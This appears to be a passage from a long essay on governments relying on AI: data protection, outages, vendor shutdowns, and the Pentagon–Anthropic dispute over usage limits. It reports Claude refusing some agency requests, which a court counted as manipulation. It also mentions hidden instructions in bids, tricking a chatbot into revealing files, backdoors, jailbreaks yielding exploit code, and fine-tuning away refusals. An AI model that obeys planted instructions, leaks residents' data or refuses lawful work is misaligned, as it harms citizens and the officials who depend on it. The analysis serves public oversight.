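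Several groups of people could therefore see the file: the town's technicians, the vendor's staff when they investigate a fault, the company that owns the computers, and anyone who breaks into their systems. Courts and prosecutors, possibly foreign ones, can also demand it. The town remains bound by European data protection law wherever it sends the file. If the vendor is American, it is also subject to the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, when the authorities present a valid legal order. Renting a server in Amsterdam therefore doesn't keep the file out of reach of an American court. American prosecutors are unlikely to want a small town's debt file, but US authorities would have more reason to want a ministry's notes on a trade dispute with the United States.

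A caseworker who pastes a citizen's file into a chatbot may be breaking the law. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns that this can give the company behind the chatbot unauthorised access to personal data, according to Security Management's *AI waarschuwt voor datalekken bij gebruik AI chatbot*. This counts as a data breach even if the company never looks at the data. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* notes that the authority was receiving more reports of breaches caused by chatbot use at work.

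In March 2025, a temporary employee of the NSW Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT with more than 12,000 rows about applicants to a housing programme in the Northern Rivers region of New South Wales. The agency's public register lists names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive personal information among the contents. Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* reports that the breach affected 2,031 people. In *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the agency stated that it had no evidence that any of the data had become public, but could not rule it out. The register describes the exposure as "ongoing", since the agency can't take back the uploaded file.

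The agency had not authorised the tool and has since introduced safeguards against such uploads. A ban alone is a weak defence when a chatbot can save staff hours of work. Staff with an approved tool have less reason to use a private account, so an office that refuses to use AI at all may protect privacy less well than one that uses it under a careful contract.

People also leak data without AI. *Misbruik van persoonsgegevens door gemeenteambtenaren* (2026), by the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes cases in which municipal officials misused residents' data, and urges municipalities to share what they learn from such cases even if this damages their reputation. An official who looks up an ex-partner's address can do serious harm, but usually to one person at a time. A chatbot that can search every file on behalf of any staff member makes such snooping easier. If it also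 answers residents, one of them might get it to reveal a neighbour's file. Instructing the model not to reveal confidential data is poor protection, for the same reason that instructing it to ignore bidders' orders is. Ordinary software should check who is asking and give the model only the files that person is allowed to see.

### An actor's face on a minister

Even when personal data isn't leaked, it can also be used for a purpose the person never agreed to. Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor, agreed in December 2024 to lend her face and voice for one year to an assistant on the government's services portal. In September 2025 she watched Prime Minister Rama present a virtual minister that looked and sounded like her. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha had feared what her double would say in parliament. Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the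 University of Tirana, explained that a person's image and voice count as personal data in Albania, so using them beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach.

Bisha sued the government. An administrative court refused in February 2026 to suspend the use of her image while the case continued, and her lawyer announced a further claim for €1 million, according to Watson's *Ihr gehört Gesicht und Stimme der KI-generierten Ministerin Diella*. The government considers her claim baseless.

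The dispute over the minister's face is about a limit that protects everyone who deals with the state. Information given for one purpose should not be freely used for another. For example, a family reports its income to one office to get a day-care place. If the same system also handles fraud inquiries, it already has the figures and doesn't need to request them from another department. Separate offices with separate files are slow and irritating, but they make this kind of reuse harder. A single AI that handled every public decision would remove that barrier unless its designers deliberately rebuilt it.

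### Running the model on government machines

A town can avoid sending files to a vendor by running an open-weight model on its own computers, which also affects how much it depends on suppliers. The woman's debt file then stays in the building, so the company that made the model can't read it, train on it or hand it over to a foreign court. The town also decides what to log and how long to keep it.

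This doesn't protect against instructions hidden in a bid, because the model still receives the town's instructions and the bids as one text. It may even help the bidder, who can download the same model and test hidden instructions on it privately, without limit. It also doesn't remove a backdoor, since a downloaded model keeps whatever it learned in training. The town could train it further on clean text, but Souly and colleagues found that this weakens a backdoor only gradually, and the town wouldn't know whether the model had one.

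The town also has to keep intruders out itself. The Medicare portal belonged to the government, and nearly 12 weeks passed between the break-in and OpenAI's email about it. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look at why government systems had failed to detect the breach. If a national agency with its own security staff can miss an intruder, a town with one technician probably will too. Its residents' files may be safer with a competent vendor. The exception is files that a foreign government might want, which the town could keep on machines it shares with neighbouring towns.

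## What happens when the AI stops working

A town that runs a model on its own machines depends on those machines, while one that rents a model depends on the vendor, the network between them, and any government that can give the vendor orders. Losing the AI for a week is a nuisance if it only tidies up memos. But if it decides housing benefit claims and nobody at the town hall has done that work for years, some tenants will miss rent payments.

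### Five causes of a shutdown

Shutdowns differ in how much warning an office gets and in who can end them.

| Cause | Usual warning | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | None | The engineers who run the system, often within hours |
| Lost connection | None, or a storm forecast | The network operator |
| Physical damage | None on the day, though an inspection may find the danger earlier | The owner of the building and equipment, sometimes after months |
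| The vendor's decision | Months if it retires an old model, perhaps none if it thinks the customer broke its terms | The vendor, unless a court intervenes |
| A government's order | Possibly none | The government that gave the order, or a court |

When a system stops for one of the first three causes, everyone involved usually wants it back. But if a vendor chose to shut it down or a government ordered it, the office has to persuade the vendor or government to reverse the decision or find a way around it, as Victor Miller did by rebuilding VIC after OpenAI closed it.

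Technical failures are frequent and mostly short. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, counted 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours at 17 AI vendors from January 2025 to mid-October 2026. They averaged about 3.6 hours. The fault often lies outside the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure, such as the computers and networks that models run on, was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's services.

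Wu also used records of automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain, to check what an outage stops. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer accounts released new trading programs, but the programs already running traded as usual. Similarly, if a town hall's staff had used a model to help write a day-care fee calculator, parents would still get their bills during an outage, but the bills would stop if the model worked out each fee itself.

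### How much downtime to expect

Availability is the share of time that a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.5% availability is down for about 44 of them. The town also needs its internet connection to work. If the connection is also 99.5% available, and the two fail independently, both work about 99.0% of the time (0.995 × 0.995), which leaves the town without its AI for about 87 hours a year.

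Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the availability of Claude's developer interface at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and describes this as substandard for business use. Anthropic's status page (2026) showed 99.46% for the 90 days to 26 August, or about 12 hours. It showed 100.0% for Claude for Government, a separate service, so a public body may be able to get a more reliable service than the ordinary product.

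If outages fell evenly across the week, an office open 40 hours a week would be affected by only about 21 of the 87 hours. But they can easily fall at a bad time, as the Claude errors of 24 August did, lasting from 7:50 to 10:36 on a Monday morning, Finnish time.

The assumption that failures are independent is also too optimistic. In late 2025 a single bad file at Cloudflare, a web security firm, knocked out both ChatGPT and the app of New Jersey's transit authority, according to The Week's *Blackouts*. In the same season, a fault in global cloud services disrupted government websites and systems in Bahrain, according to the country's Information & eGovernment Authority (2025). One service can also fail because of another. Anthropic (2026) recorded nearly 25 hours in November 2026 when many of Claude's requests to Microsoft's email and calendar software failed because of a fault at Microsoft.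 For much of that time, an office that used Claude to sort its email would have been unable to do so, even though the model itself was working.

That fault came during an unusually bad week for outages. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Many people suspected an attack. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article, reports that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) lists a different official explanation for nearly every outage, including overloaded old equipment at the aviation agency and a botched software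 update at Apple.

AI did play an indirect part in at least one of these outages. AI tools have found many security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to patch them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on systems that did not restart properly after such patching. Offices that use AI, like any others, risk an outage if they patch quickly and a break-in if they wait.

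### The fire in Daejeon

Availability figures for 90 days don't measure the risk of rare disasters. On 26 September 2025 a battery exploded at a South Korean state data centre in Daejeon, and the fire put more than 700 government systems out of action. Full recovery took 95 days, and a system that was down for all 95 would need about 52 years without another fault to average 99.5% availability.

State auditors found that the fire could have been avoided. According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), two unlicensed subcontractors were replacing batteries without turning off the power to the rack. Five months earlier, an official had refused a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. The centre had estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, but the auditors put it at 351.1 billion, including social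 costs.

Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reports that the government's intranet was still down three days after the fire began, which held up policy decisions and purchases. Officials went back to older methods. The industry ministry had to make written arrangements for a trade delegation's flights and hotels, and residents had to visit a community centre to file a complaint. South Korea's Ministry of Justice (2025) had immigration officers type in travellers' addresses at the counter. The disease control agency took reports of the most dangerous infections by telephone and set up temporary online forms for the others within a day.

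These methods worked because the fire had destroyed equipment but not people's knowledge. Immigration officers knew which address they needed, and doctors knew which diseases to report. But people could not replace all the data from memory. By the end of October the government had restored 89% of the systems, but in Asia Business Daily's *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored*, the director of the data service acknowledged that data had been lost from the G-Drive, which stored officials' work files online.

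### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order shut down two working AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for selected cybersecurity partners. The order, which Anthropic received on 12 June, told the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

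Anthropic disabled both models for all customers late that evening, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models remained available.

The government cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details, that the technique was narrow, and that other public models could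 find the same flaws. It argued that no developer could release a new model under that standard. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its later tests support its case, since every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* also cites a New York Times report that some officials involved came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading.

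On 26 June the government let a first group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day. An office that relied on Fable 5 would have been without it for about 18 days, which alone would reduce its availability for the year to 95%. Anthropic restored the service with a new filter that blocks the reported technique but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests, which then go to an older model. A permit office would hardly notice this change, but it would have to test the system again after a larger one.

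The suspension drew strong criticism in Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a French politician, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be cut off overnight. A European Commission spokesman said US export controls should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU's own cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access, and that Brussels had to take the matter up with Washington. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the suspension as the arrival of the long-feared "kill switch", the remote suspension of a digital service, and warns that hosting American services in France would not prevent another.

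Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, replies that the US government did not aim the shutdown at Europe. It had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone. When it turned to the law, its strongest tool was export control, which applies to foreigners. Americans also lost access to the models. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, also calls the fears overblown, because a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less damage to the most profitable American companies.

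This is convincing about the motive, which matters for predicting whether Washington would do the same in a trade dispute. But when an office loses its model, applications go unanswered even if the shutdown was accidental. Christakis accepts that one government cut off the whole world's access to the models after what was reportedly a ninety-minute ultimatum. Reiners notes that the EU has since asked Washington to guarantee access to American AI, without success.

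The practical damage to public offices was probably small, since few could have come to depend on a model in three days. The offices most at risk had software that automatically switches to a vendor's newest model, a set-up that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* singles out. An office still using an older Claude model it had already tested would have lost nothing. An order that also covered the older models would have been far more serious.

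### Government in an emergency

Unlike a shop, a government can't close while its computers are down. It has more decisions to make in a flood or an epidemic, such as which roads to close and who gets the spare generators. Power and networks are also most likely to fail at such times, so an AI with good average availability may be down when a town most needs it. For example, if a connection is down for 44 hours a year and 12 of those hours fall within one two-day storm, the town has no AI for a quarter of the storm, even though the connection works 99.5% of the year.

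People fail in emergencies too. Officials may be unable to reach a flooded town hall, and many may fall ill at once in an epidemic, while a model hosted in another region keeps running. Governments also relied on computers long before chatbots, and few people would conclude from the Daejeon fire that South Korea should go back to paper. So the argument doesn't rule out using AI in government, but it does count against any arrangement in which nobody could make a decision without the AI. If an AI that has decided alone for years fails, officials may lose information they need, as they would when a database fails, and also find that no one remembers how to weigh one family's claim against another's.

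How much an outage matters depends on how long the decision can wait. A builder can usually wait four hours for a skip permit, but someone having a heart attack can't wait that long for an ambulance. South Korea now plans to sort its roughly 15,000 public systems by importance. The 76 in the top class will run at two separate data centres so that they can recover within an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. A town could grade its decisions the same way before delegating any.

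### Vendors, local models and people as backups

The obvious precaution is to add a second vendor. If two vendors are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. The town would still lose its connection for 44 hours a year, so a second vendor cuts total downtime from 87 hours to 44. Adding a second connection, perhaps by satellite, would bring the total below half an hour. But a shared fault, such as Cloudflare's, can undo most of this gain.

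A second vendor in the same country is also weak protection against that country's government. DW reports that around the time of the Anthropic order, OpenAI was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Two models also won't always agree, so if the main model fails at noon, two families with identical circumstances could get different decisions on the same day. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check whether a substitute model needs its own review before sending it work. A benefits office would have to test its reserve model as thoroughly as its main one.

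An open-weight model on the town's own computers avoids several of these problems. It works without an internet connection, and neither a vendor nor a foreign government can remotely delete files the town has already downloaded. But the town depends on its own hardware. If a part fails and the replacement takes ten days, the system is down for 240 hours, more than five years' worth of outages at 99.5% uptime. South Korea's government ran the Daejeon centre itself, and it still caught fire. A small local model may work best as a reserve that handles urgent cases until the main service returns.

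Staff with paper forms can keep working through almost any of these shutdowns, though slowly. Suppose the office described earlier, which decides 200,000 claims a year, has kept ten of its hundred officials. Almost 10,000 claims would arrive during an 18-day shutdown, and the ten officials could decide about 1,000 of them at the old pace. They would need to know in advance which thousand to take first. They would also need a recent copy of the open files and a written version of the rules, because instructions stored only in the AI system would disappear with it.

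Skills also fade. Wu cites research in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. This is encouraging for offices where AI advises or drafts, because those agents were still doing the job themselves, but it is weaker evidence about officials who have only clicked "approve". South Korea plans to make its agencies practise disaster recovery under realistic conditions at least once a year, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, 2030년까지 전 시스템 재해복구 구축…민간 클라우드 활용*. A benefits office could have staff decide one day's claims each month without the AI, which would keep them in practice and let the office regularly compare their error rate with the model's.

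### Stopping a system on purpose

Sometimes an office needs to shut the AI down deliberately. If a model has begun to count carers' payments as wages, it will produce more wrongful refusals for as long as it keeps running. Albania's Constitutional Court required public bodies to be able to suspend an AI system if someone may have manipulated its data, and the same reasoning applies to a serious error that nobody intended.

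Measures that keep a system running can make it harder to stop. Backup software that notices a halted model may send the claims to a second copy with the same faulty instructions. The software therefore has to distinguish a breakdown, when the backup should take over, from an order to stop, when it shouldn't. People can also be reluctant to shut a system down. The Korea Times reports that during the Daejeon fire, the data centre asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment in case it damaged the network.

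Officials will also hesitate to stop an AI if nothing can replace it. New York left its business chatbot online for almost two years after reporters exposed its errors, even though businesses could have managed without it. A benefits office with no other way to pay people would find it much harder to stop its model, even with good evidence of error. Trained staff and a tested backup keep decisions going during an outage and also make it easier to switch off a bad system.

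The office also has to decide what happens to each kind of case when the system stops. For benefits, it is usually safer to keep paying people who already receive them and hold back new refusals. For demolition orders, it is safer to do nothing until a person has looked at the file. An AI agent halted halfway through a task may have told a family that its grant is approved without telling the payments office, so someone has to check unfinished work before the system restarts.

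If officials can easily stop an AI system, they can also easily abuse that power. A mayor could halt the permit system on the day it is due to approve a rival's building. One safeguard is to let any senior official stop the system at once, but require them to record the reason and get the council to confirm the stop within a few days.

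## Who controls a government's AI

A company that supplies a government's AI can gain power over that government without ever shutting the system down. Suppose a town's benefits system has run for five years without an outage. The vendor then raises its price by a quarter and changes its terms to bar the model from helping with eviction cases. The town dislikes both changes but accepts them because moving to another system would be worse. The town is dependent, meaning that it can't readily do without the system or change its supplier, and this gives leverage to whoever controls the system. Unlike a shutdown, which is obvious within minutes, dependence may go unnoticed until the town disagrees with the vendor.

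### How a vendor gains leverage

Part of a vendor's leverage comes from the cost of switching. Suppose the town pays €100,000 a year and a rival offers an equally good service for the same price. Switching would cost €150,000, because staff would have to rewrite the instructions, connect the new model to the town's records and test it on old cases. Spread over a five-year contract, that is €30,000 a year, so the current vendor could charge up to €130,000 a year before switching would save the town money. It could instead keep its price and impose worse terms, as long as the town would pay no more than €30,000 a year to avoid them. A vendor that charges every customer the same list price has less room to do this, because customers who can switch easily will leave.

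Terms of use limit what customers may do with a model. OpenAI relied on such terms when it cut off Victor Miller's chatbot. A written ban works only if customers obey it or the vendor catches them breaking it, whereas training affects the model directly. A model trained to avoid helping to evict families may refuse to draft a lawful eviction order even though nothing in the town's contract forbids it. The vendor can also change the model's behaviour later, as Anthropic did by adding a filter when it restored Fable 5. The town can test for such changes but can't reverse them.

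If officials lose their skills, the town also loses its last alternative, having people decide again. Take the benefits office that has cut its hundred officials to ten. If each experienced official can train two newcomers a year, the office will have 30 officials after one year and 90 after two, and won't be back to full strength until the third. Until then, it will accept almost any terms from its vendor that are better than two years of late benefits. Lost skill also makes it harder to change vendors, because the office needs people who can decide difficult claims to write a good test of a rival's model.

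### The Pentagon's demand

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is the clearest test so far of who controls a government's AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy for Claude Gov, the special versions the Pentagon used. The policy allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

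In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile,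 because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. A government that considers forcing a company to keep supplying a product already depends on that product to some degree.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but allowed agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks.

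The Pentagon also had power over its supplier. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. A town the size of Humppila could not threaten a vendor in this way and would have to accept the standard terms or leave.

### What agencies had to replace

Agencies quickly removed Claude where staff used it as a standalone tool. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI platform. The federal personnel office blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. On 2 March, the health department told employees to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. That work is easier to do before an order arrives. The nuclear weapons agency told teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI.

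Removing Claude from other companies' products was harder. Trade associations told the California court that their members might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, contractors must stop using Claude "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, but it isn't clear whether this covers software that only indirectly supports the contract, such as an accounting program that runs on Claude. Some contractors may remove every Anthropic product to be safe.

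A replacement also needs approval. Before the Pentagon used any new Claude model on its systems, it and its cloud providers tested the model's security and compared its answers with those of people and earlier models. A rival's model would presumably need similar checks. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support top-secret work.

The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the military was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, which left open whether it still used Claude for anything else.

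### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. It won in California and lost at the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
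| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage the product, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stays in force |

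In California, the government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this, and the government did not rebut it. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests and decides whether to use.

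The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Judge Rita Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and publicly defended its terms. The timing also counted against the government. Michael's memo justifying the designation was dated three days after Hegseth announced it on social media. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

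A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulating how it works, whatever the reason. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but they made no difference because the law concerns what a supplier does to a product.

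The evidence of actual disruption was modest. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also reportedly questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation, identified in media reports as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The majority nevertheless found that the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. That finding is reasonable up to a point, since a commander can't rely on a tool that might refuse, even if it never has.

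Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike. The National Law Review adds that the reading might even cover a software company that can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

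The majority's reading describes dependence well, because a developer's training shapes what a customer can do with a model. But it hardly distinguishes one developer from another. A chatbot's behaviour always comes from training, so by this standard Anthropic's competitors manipulate their models too. The reading therefore gives the government great discretion over which suppliers to exclude.

The courts can both be right about the definitions, because the laws use different words. Their accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, while the D.C. Circuit found that he had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. The majority pointed out that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy for AI safety. Lin regarded the continued negotiations as evidence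 that the Pentagon didn't really think the company was dangerous.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation stands, and contractors still have to keep Claude out of the federal work it covers.

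### A private veto or a protection for citizens

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. If Congress has allowed a use of force or surveillance, a supplier that forbids it overrules people with a better claim to decide. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a vendor keeping control over how the military lawfully uses technology it can't do without.

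As an example of such control, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander who had to call a company for permission during an attack would depend directly on that company.

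The objection also applies to less dramatic decisions. A vendor that can forbid the use of its model in autonomous weapons can also forbid a town from using it for evictions or for investigating the vendor's taxes. People who like the first restriction may dislike the others, but the same power lets the vendor impose all three.

Anthropic's supporters can reply that a supplier may decide what it sells. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic had published its views, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A limit that a customer knows about before signing is much easier to accept than one introduced during a war. This reply gets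 weaker as the government becomes more dependent on the supplier, because a customer that can't leave has no real choice about the terms.

Another argument is that the limits protect citizens. A government that wants to watch millions of people has traditionally needed thousands of officials, some of whom may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI that does the same work removes this check unless it also refuses. Amodei's point about outdated law adds to the worry, since a practice can be lawful only because nobody thought it feasible when the law was written.

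But a vendor's refusal is a weaker check on a government than the consciences of thousands of officials. The officials decide separately, so the government has to persuade or replace many of them, whereas one company decides for every copy of its model and can change its mind under pressure. The government can also find a more willing supplier. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater", but Anthropic had no power to change them.

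A vendor's limits can therefore delay a dangerous use and draw public attention to it, as this dispute did, but they can't reliably prevent it. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind every supplier and every agency, and voters could change it. Until a legislature passes one, citizens may welcome a company's refusal, but they can't make the company keep refusing.

### Preparing to leave

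Before any dispute arises, a government can reduce its dependence on a vendor by preparing to switch to another. The town in the first example could keep its instructions, past cases and tests in a form that works with any model. It could also negotiate a contract that fixes the model version for a set period, requires notice of new terms and obliges the vendor to help the town switch.

Keeping a second vendor ready goes further but costs money every year. Suppose the town spends €20,000 a year testing a reserve model, which cuts the cost of switching from €150,000 to €50,000. Over five years, the most the main vendor can overcharge falls from €30,000 a year to €10,000. The town saves at most €20,000 a year, which is what it spends on testing, so it gains nothing on price alone. The reserve is worth having only if the town also values protection against outages or unwelcome terms. That protection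 is probably worth paying for when the AI handles benefits, but not when it tidies up memos.

Having several vendors is little help if they all impose the same terms. The Pentagon was big enough to prevent this. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Towns would have to negotiate together to have similar influence, perhaps through a national purchasing body.

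### National and open-weight models

Many governments would prefer a supplier from their own country. A domestic supplier protects them from foreign orders like the one that suspended Fable 5, but not from disagreements with the supplier itself, such as the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which are both American. A state-owned model would remove the private company's veto, but it would give the ministry that trains the model power over every town that uses it, including towns run by the opposition. The country would also have to pay for computers and specialists, even if its model turned out worse than those on the market.

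The EU has proposed four levels of sovereignty for cloud and AI services. Levels make sense because independence is expensive and some systems need it far more than others. A parks department's events calendar can run almost anywhere, but a ministry's notes on a trade dispute with the United States should probably not depend on an American vendor. However, officials have good reason to choose too high a level, because nobody will blame them for excessive caution. Their government then pays for protection it doesn't need and has fewer suppliers to choose from.

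An open-weight model gives a government more control than a model hosted by its developer, and it costs less than building one. The developer can't retrain a downloaded copy or raise its price, so a town can keep using the same version for years, including while it tests a newer one.

A government that runs a model on its own systems still depends on the developer, as Claude Gov shows. Anthropic could neither change Claude Gov nor switch it off on the Pentagon's systems, which gave the Pentagon some of the advantages of an open-weight model, although Claude Gov isn't one. But the Pentagon still needed Anthropic for the next version, and the usage policy still applied. A town with a downloaded model also depends on someone to release a better one, and the licence may forbid some uses. If the developer stops publishing its models, the town can keep the old one, but that model will gradually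 fall behind newer ones.

The developer's choices also remain in the model's files, which is one reason a model's origin matters even when it runs in the town hall. DeepSeek's answers, for example, still consistently support the Chinese government's positions after someone downloads the model. The Record reported in November 2026 that members of the US Congress had raised concerns about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Even a town that runs such a model on its own machines has to test what the model does with residents' files. If officials reject Chinese models, they have fewer open-weight models to choose from and may have to accept a weaker one or go back to a vendor.

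A town with enough technical skill can train an open-weight model further to remove refusals it dislikes. That helps a housing office whose model won't draft lawful eviction orders. But a police force could use the same method to remove a model's refusal to track protesters, and no vendor could effectively object. Residents would then have to rely on the courts, the council and the officers themselves to stop the tracking.

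## Whether political questions can be turned into technical ones

Suppose a city has solved every problem discussed so far. Its model is accurate and secure, it runs on the city's own machines, and trained staff can take over if it stops. The city can afford one more project this year: a clinic that would prevent two deaths, a flood barrier that would protect 150 homes, or a shelter that would give homeless people 20,000 nights indoors. Everyone accepts these forecasts. The council asks the model which project to fund.

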